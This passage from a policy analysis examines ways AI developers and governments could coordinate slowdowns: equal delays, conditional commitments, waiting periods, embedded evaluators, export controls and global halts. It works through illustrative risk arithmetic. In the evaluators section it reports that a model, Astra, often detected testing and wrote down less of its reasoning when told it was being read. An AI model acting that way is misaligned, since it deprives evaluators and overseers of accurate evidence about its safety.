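These disputes are the best argument for equal rules. Nobody has to admit to being less trustworthy than a rival to accept the same delay. Inspectors can also check whether a company has waited 60 days, or stayed below a limit on computing power, without judging the quality of its safety research. Lifland favours caps on the computing power used for AI research over thresholds that require proof of safety. This is compatible with the survey's warning about compute, because a cap can slow everyone down even if computing power is a poor measure of risk.

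In the example, equal delays work well when the most careful developer, A, is already ahead. They leave the order unchanged, so A stays first as long as the agreement covers every rival that could overtake it, or lasts less time than A's lead over the rivals outside the agreement.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for American companies may meet that second condition. Lifland estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement. These delays are shorter than the 6-to-12-month lead over China that Amodei describes, though both the delays and the lead are rough figures.

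Equal delays work much less well if the least careful developer is ahead. Suppose C would finish at month 24, B at 26 and A at 28. If all three delay by the same number of months, C still finishes first and the risk is still 40%, unless C uses the time to make its system safer. Drawing lots to decide which developer may go first would lower the average risk to about 23%.

An equal agreement may still be the better choice if it is much easier to sign. Suppose a treaty putting A first would cut the risk from 40% to 10% but has only a 20% chance of being accepted. The expected risk is then 34%. If an equal delay has an 80% chance of being accepted and would give C enough time to halve its risk to 20%, the expected risk is 24%.

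Countries can cooperate in some ways without ranking which of them is more careful. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and neither had to accept that the other was more careful. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment than a long delay. And if C wasted the time it gained from an equal delay, the risk would stay at 40%, and even the treaty with a 20% chance of acceptance would be the better choice.

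## Commitments that depend on who is bound and who leads

A developer can promise restraint on the condition that certain things are true of its rivals. This can avoid the main fault of equal pledges, which is that they can require a developer to slow down even when that would give the lead to someone more dangerous. But someone has to decide whether the condition is met, and under most existing promises that is the company that would have to slow down.

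### Promises by single companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

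This would do more than an ordinary pause, because the careful project would keep its lead and gain OpenAI's help, and the two would no longer pressure each other to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to success. It never has to act if it believes that it is the most careful developer or that it will finish first.

The promise has had little visible effect. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could improve itself without people as soon as 2027. If that is right, and if Anthropic counts as a careful project, the condition for keeping the promise may soon be met. Yet OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention the Charter when they wrote about competition and safety in November 2026.

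Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

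This makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards protect the public much less. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second poorly guarded system can escape too.

A rival's release is easy to see, but OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are comparable. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements, and each could then cite the others as justification. The promise to stay more protective limits how far the requirements can fall, but that limit depends on the safeguards of the least careful company.

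### What Appendix A covers

Anthropic's conditional promises are more detailed. They appear in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| What Anthropic believes | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
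| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

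METR found that Anthropic has about doubled its speed, which suggests that the threshold may be near. But METR's comparison differs from the one in the policy, and Anthropic decides when its models have crossed the threshold.

The two promises to delay leave a gap.

| | All close competitors have strong precautions | At least one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Promise to delay | Promise to delay |
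| The race is close, or Anthropic is behind | Promise to delay until it matches them | No promise to delay |

In a close race, one careless rival is enough to leave Anthropic free to continue development. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is only 41%. The commitment would also bind Anthropic only if it had strong evidence of each competitor's precautions, so it could be free to continue even if all four were careful but one was secretive.

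Anthropic left this gap because delaying alone could put the careless rival ahead. But the leading American companies are so close together that the gap covers the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in that situation.

Even the promise that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead has a weakness, because delaying uses up the lead that makes delay safe. If a company with a six-month lead delays for five months, it gains five months of research but has only one month of lead left. If it still lacks a strong safety argument by then, it may resume work in the kind of close race that encourages haste.

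A promise to match careful competitors also depends on someone going first. If two companies each promise to adopt strong precautions once the other has, both can keep their word without either acting. Once either company adopts the precautions and proves it, the other is bound to do the same.

If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers would create the risk anyway, its report must still explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

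Anthropic also reserves the right to pause when none of the conditions applies, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Amodei presented the six-week training delay of autumn 2026 as voluntary. Such delays show the company can do more than it has promised, but rivals and regulators can't count on them.

### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown could address the case of a close race, which Appendix A leaves open, because a careful leader could then wait without losing its lead. The limit on joint delay still applies if some developers stay outside the agreement.

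In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help make this possible. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. It does not yet ask for a slowdown, and it does not specify what would trigger one or who would judge when to start it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that the companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

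Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, defend preparation of this kind in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They think a serious risk from automated AI research is possible but uncertain, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is a good argument for building the tools now, since a government that waits for proof of danger may then have no way to slow anyone down.

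Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing three steps: outside evaluators in every frontier company, the agreement among companies in democratic countries described earlier, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He considers today's models good subjects for that research. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend the time on alignment.

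The agreement among companies might use capability checkpoints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can break into software by itself at a certain rate. Its developer would have to pass specified alignment checks before continuing. The companies could also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

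American competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to restrict production, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. Holland & Knight's lawyers doubt that even a compelling safety argument would save a joint slowdown that a court classified this way. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be easier to defend, but it would not stop the race.

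Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate or to waive some of these restrictions. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would then write the rules, protected by an antitrust waiver, Boston 25 News reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise argues that the plan would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. The objection has force even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement that keeps the most careful developer ahead also preserves the largest companies' lead.

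The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman's reply that companies can start without waiting for a waiver or a new law. OpenAI already writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other companies will develop their own. But a company that acts alone has no assurance that its rivals are accepting similar delays.

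### A waiting period

In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to slow frontier progress more generally. The most specific limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

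The completion of a new model triggers the wait, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the model is dangerous. Researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. Suppose that research proceeds at speed u with the older model and v with the new one. A wait of W days then delays the next generation by

W × (1 − u/v)

provided that the researchers cannot finish the work before the wait ends. The table shows the delay per generation for the period Anthropic has adopted for itself and for the proposed legal limits.

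| Research speed with the new model, compared with the older one | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule has little effect while new models speed up research only a little, and much more when each one speeds it up greatly. If new models eventually did nearly all the work, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, so Anthropic's own rule is a weak limit on a very fast race, though the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

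Whether the rule keeps the leader ahead depends on which models it covers. If it covers each company's best model, leader and follower both wait. If it covers only models that advance the industry's frontier, the follower can match the leader's model without waiting. With a 90-day wait and models that double the speed of research, a two-month lead would disappear within two generations.

Companies could also weaken the rule by improving models in many small steps and disputing which versions count as new. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work. A similar exemption in law would be hard to police because safety research can also make models more useful, as it did with ChatGPT.

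A legal limit would bind American companies that ignore voluntary ones. Google, for instance, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the whole plan would fail if the regulator failed. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it.

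### Shared standards at OpenAI

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They call for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They argue that shared standards would let careful companies avoid a competitive disadvantage.

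Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. To continue past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models.

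Requiring safeguards as well as measuring capability accounts for differences between developers, because a careful company could continue at a threshold where a careless one had to stop. But if capability is measured by perplexity, companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text and split it into tokens the same way, and a model that saw the text in training will appear better than it is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it does not show directly whether the model can hack or deceive.

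The proposal does not name who would decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had made a similar criticism of an earlier OpenAI framework, which described the limits on state laws much more fully than the thresholds, the measurements or the bodies that would assess companies.

### Why a fixed order appeals to the leader

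If developers slow down together in a way that preserves their ranking, the leader has to wait but stays first. The developer in second place also has to wait, and it loses some of its chance to overtake the leader.

In an invented example, the leader in an open race has a 70% chance of finishing first, the follower has a 30% chance, and the risk of disaster is 30%. An agreement would guarantee that the leader finishes first and halve the risk to 15%. The two developers value the possible results as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where enmity is how much a developer minds its rival winning.

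| Enmity | Leader, open race | Leader, agreement | Follower, open race | Follower, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0 |

The agreement halves the risk for both and benefits the leader in every row, but the follower gains only if its enmity is below about 0.42. If the follower thought the risk in an open race was 50%, it would accept the agreement up to an enmity of 0.7.

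A leader could therefore make the agreement more attractive by sharing the benefits of its technology, or by accepting limits on what it could do to the follower afterwards. Altman and Brockman write that they want many companies to succeed rather than a race with a single winner. A credible promise to that effect would lower the follower's enmity, while announcing that a rival must not be first is likely to raise it.

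The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a related model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but a smaller supply of chips does not stop it. The newspaper criticises Amodei's September essay for devoting three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

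### Minimum standards

Governments could raise the standard of the least careful developers instead of holding everyone back equally. Suppose developers A, B and C have risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, as in the earlier example, and chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being first. The average risk is 19%. Halving C's risk lowers the average to 15%, while halving A's lowers it only to 16.5%, even though A is more than twice as likely to be first.

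A minimum standard does not require anyone to rank the companies. It applies to all of them but mostly changes the behaviour of those below it. If meeting the standard also slows those companies down, they become less likely to develop advanced AI first.

Amodei proposed standards of this kind in June 2026. Frontier developers would have to protect their model weights and development systems from outsiders and insiders, and the government could block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. A regulator would judge whether companies complied, but it might review a model before release and miss dangers that arose while the company was using it internally.

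Standards that can pass into law may also be weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Such a law can still improve practices at the worst companies, but it does little about risks that every company finds hard to control. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to work together to remove the risk of catastrophe.

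Another danger is that the legal minimum becomes a maximum. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the law. In thezvi, Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He also notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California law and another for its own use.

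### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these designs depend on facts that only the companies know. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of that assurance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator working inside two rival companies could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing trade secrets. Appendix A would then be more useful, because Anthropic would have better evidence about its competitors' precautions.

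The evaluators need to be good enough to change minds. In the trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman, with the payoffs used earlier, holding back was the better choice if a country was more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. Suppose its confidence is only 40%. Evaluators then inspect the rival and report no sign of racing. They never accuse a rival that is holding back, but they miss a fraction m of those that are racing. The country's confidence becomes

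0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × m)

If the evaluators miss 30% of races, a favourable report raises confidence to 69%, and holding back is the better choice. If they miss 70%, the report raises confidence only to 49%, which is not enough to change the decision.

Evaluators may also confirm that a company followed its procedures without knowing whether its model is safe. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, and the testers could not have stopped the release even with better access.

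Companies can still choose their evaluators and limit what those evaluators see. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such arrangements would remain "company-controlled" until the companies had settled and published the terms, according to Boston 25 News. A law could fix the terms and require every company to accept evaluators, but it would not put American evaluators inside Chinese companies.

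### Export controls

Controls on advanced chips work somewhat like the European Union's border carbon charge. Both limit how much outsiders gain when insiders restrain themselves. If China develops AI more slowly, American companies can safely delay for longer.

A foreign steelmaker pays a lower border charge if it cuts its emissions, but a Chinese AI company that adopts excellent safety practices still cannot buy the restricted chips, because the US government decides according to the buyer's country. The controls may therefore slow a careless company without giving it any reason to become careful.

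Export controls on chips are also hard to enforce. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and that Chinese users can remotely rent powerful American chips in data centres there. The Trump administration maintains controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China some less advanced ones. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

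The price in lost cooperation is harder to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies can safely delay for four months if China does not cooperate and for 24 if it does. Without export controls, there is a 40% chance that China cooperates, so the average safe delay is

0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 4 = 12 months

Controls that slow China by six months raise the safe delay without cooperation from four months to ten. The average delay then exceeds 12 months if the chance of cooperation stays above 14%. If smuggling and rented chips reduce the effect of the controls to three months, the chance of cooperation has to stay above 29%. This comparison treats every month as equally useful, which favours long delays that companies might not use well.

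Offering China chips in return for verified safety would make the export controls more like a carbon border charge. China would gain by cooperating, and the United States could withdraw the chips if inspectors found a breach. But the chips would also strengthen China's AI developers, and its armed forces might use them. For people who think an authoritarian government must not develop advanced AI first, that could outweigh the gain in safety.

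### A joint project or a halt for everyone

The disputes over who goes first would end if there were only one project. Governments could put the most advanced AI development under an international body, stop such work elsewhere, and share the results. This would be a public version of the offer in OpenAI's Charter, with rivals joining forces before one of them wins.

A single project would have no rival to overtake it, so it could take its time. It could combine the best safety researchers from several countries and use the most careful developer's methods. Countries that are behind would have more reason to join it than to join a slowdown that keeps them behind, since they would share in the result. Countries outside the race might also have more reason to join. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that they could lose influence over the rules if the United States and China dominate the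 technology.

The members of a joint project would have to agree on who gives the AI system its orders. If a small group gained control, there would be no comparable system to resist it, and if the project made a serious technical mistake, there would be no competitor who might have found a better method. The members could also take what they learned home and start secret projects. Preventing that would require inspections almost as thorough as those for a worldwide halt.

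The United States made a similar offer for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The plan failed largely because neither side would accept the other's order. A joint AI project would have the same problem, since the leader would have to share its models before it could be sure the others had stopped.

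Under a universal halt, no one develops advanced AI first. Such a halt is the only one of these designs that would clearly help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no developer could control much more capable AI. People could still use existing models, as Rodriguez points out, and researchers could keep studying them.

Amodei considers a full slowdown or pause the hardest of four possible international agreements. Boston 25 News lists the three easier ones as a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests before release, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

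Missiles were easier to count than AI training runs. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could see missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to monitor chips or enter the buildings. A halt to all large training runs would be simpler to define than a limit on the rate of self-improvement, but inspectors would still need to distinguish training from ordinary use.

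The task would also get harder over time. If better methods cut the computing power a given model needs by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years. A halt that restricts only large data centres would therefore weaken as research continued. A halt that also restricted research would stay effective for longer, but would be much harder for inspectors to enforce.

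If a halt fails, a careless developer could finish first. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer finishes first and 40% if a secret project breaks the halt. The halt then lowers the total risk only if a secret project is less than 25% likely to succeed. If the risks are instead 90% and 95%, the halt lowers the total risk unless a secret project is more than about 95% likely to succeed. So the less likely the careful developer is to keep control, the less reliable the inspections need to be.

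If everyone observed a halt, Amodei's fear that authoritarian states might build AI first would not be a reason to reject it. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. Amodei's other reasons to reject a halt are that AI could bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. A halt would delay the treatments and scientific discoveries he hopes for, and people who would have benefited might die before it ended.

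The parties to a halt would also need a way to end it. If they set a date in advance, every developer would have a reason to prepare to race once that date came. If they waited for convincing evidence of safety, they would need a judge they all trusted, and any country that expected to be first after the halt would have a reason to press for an early verdict.
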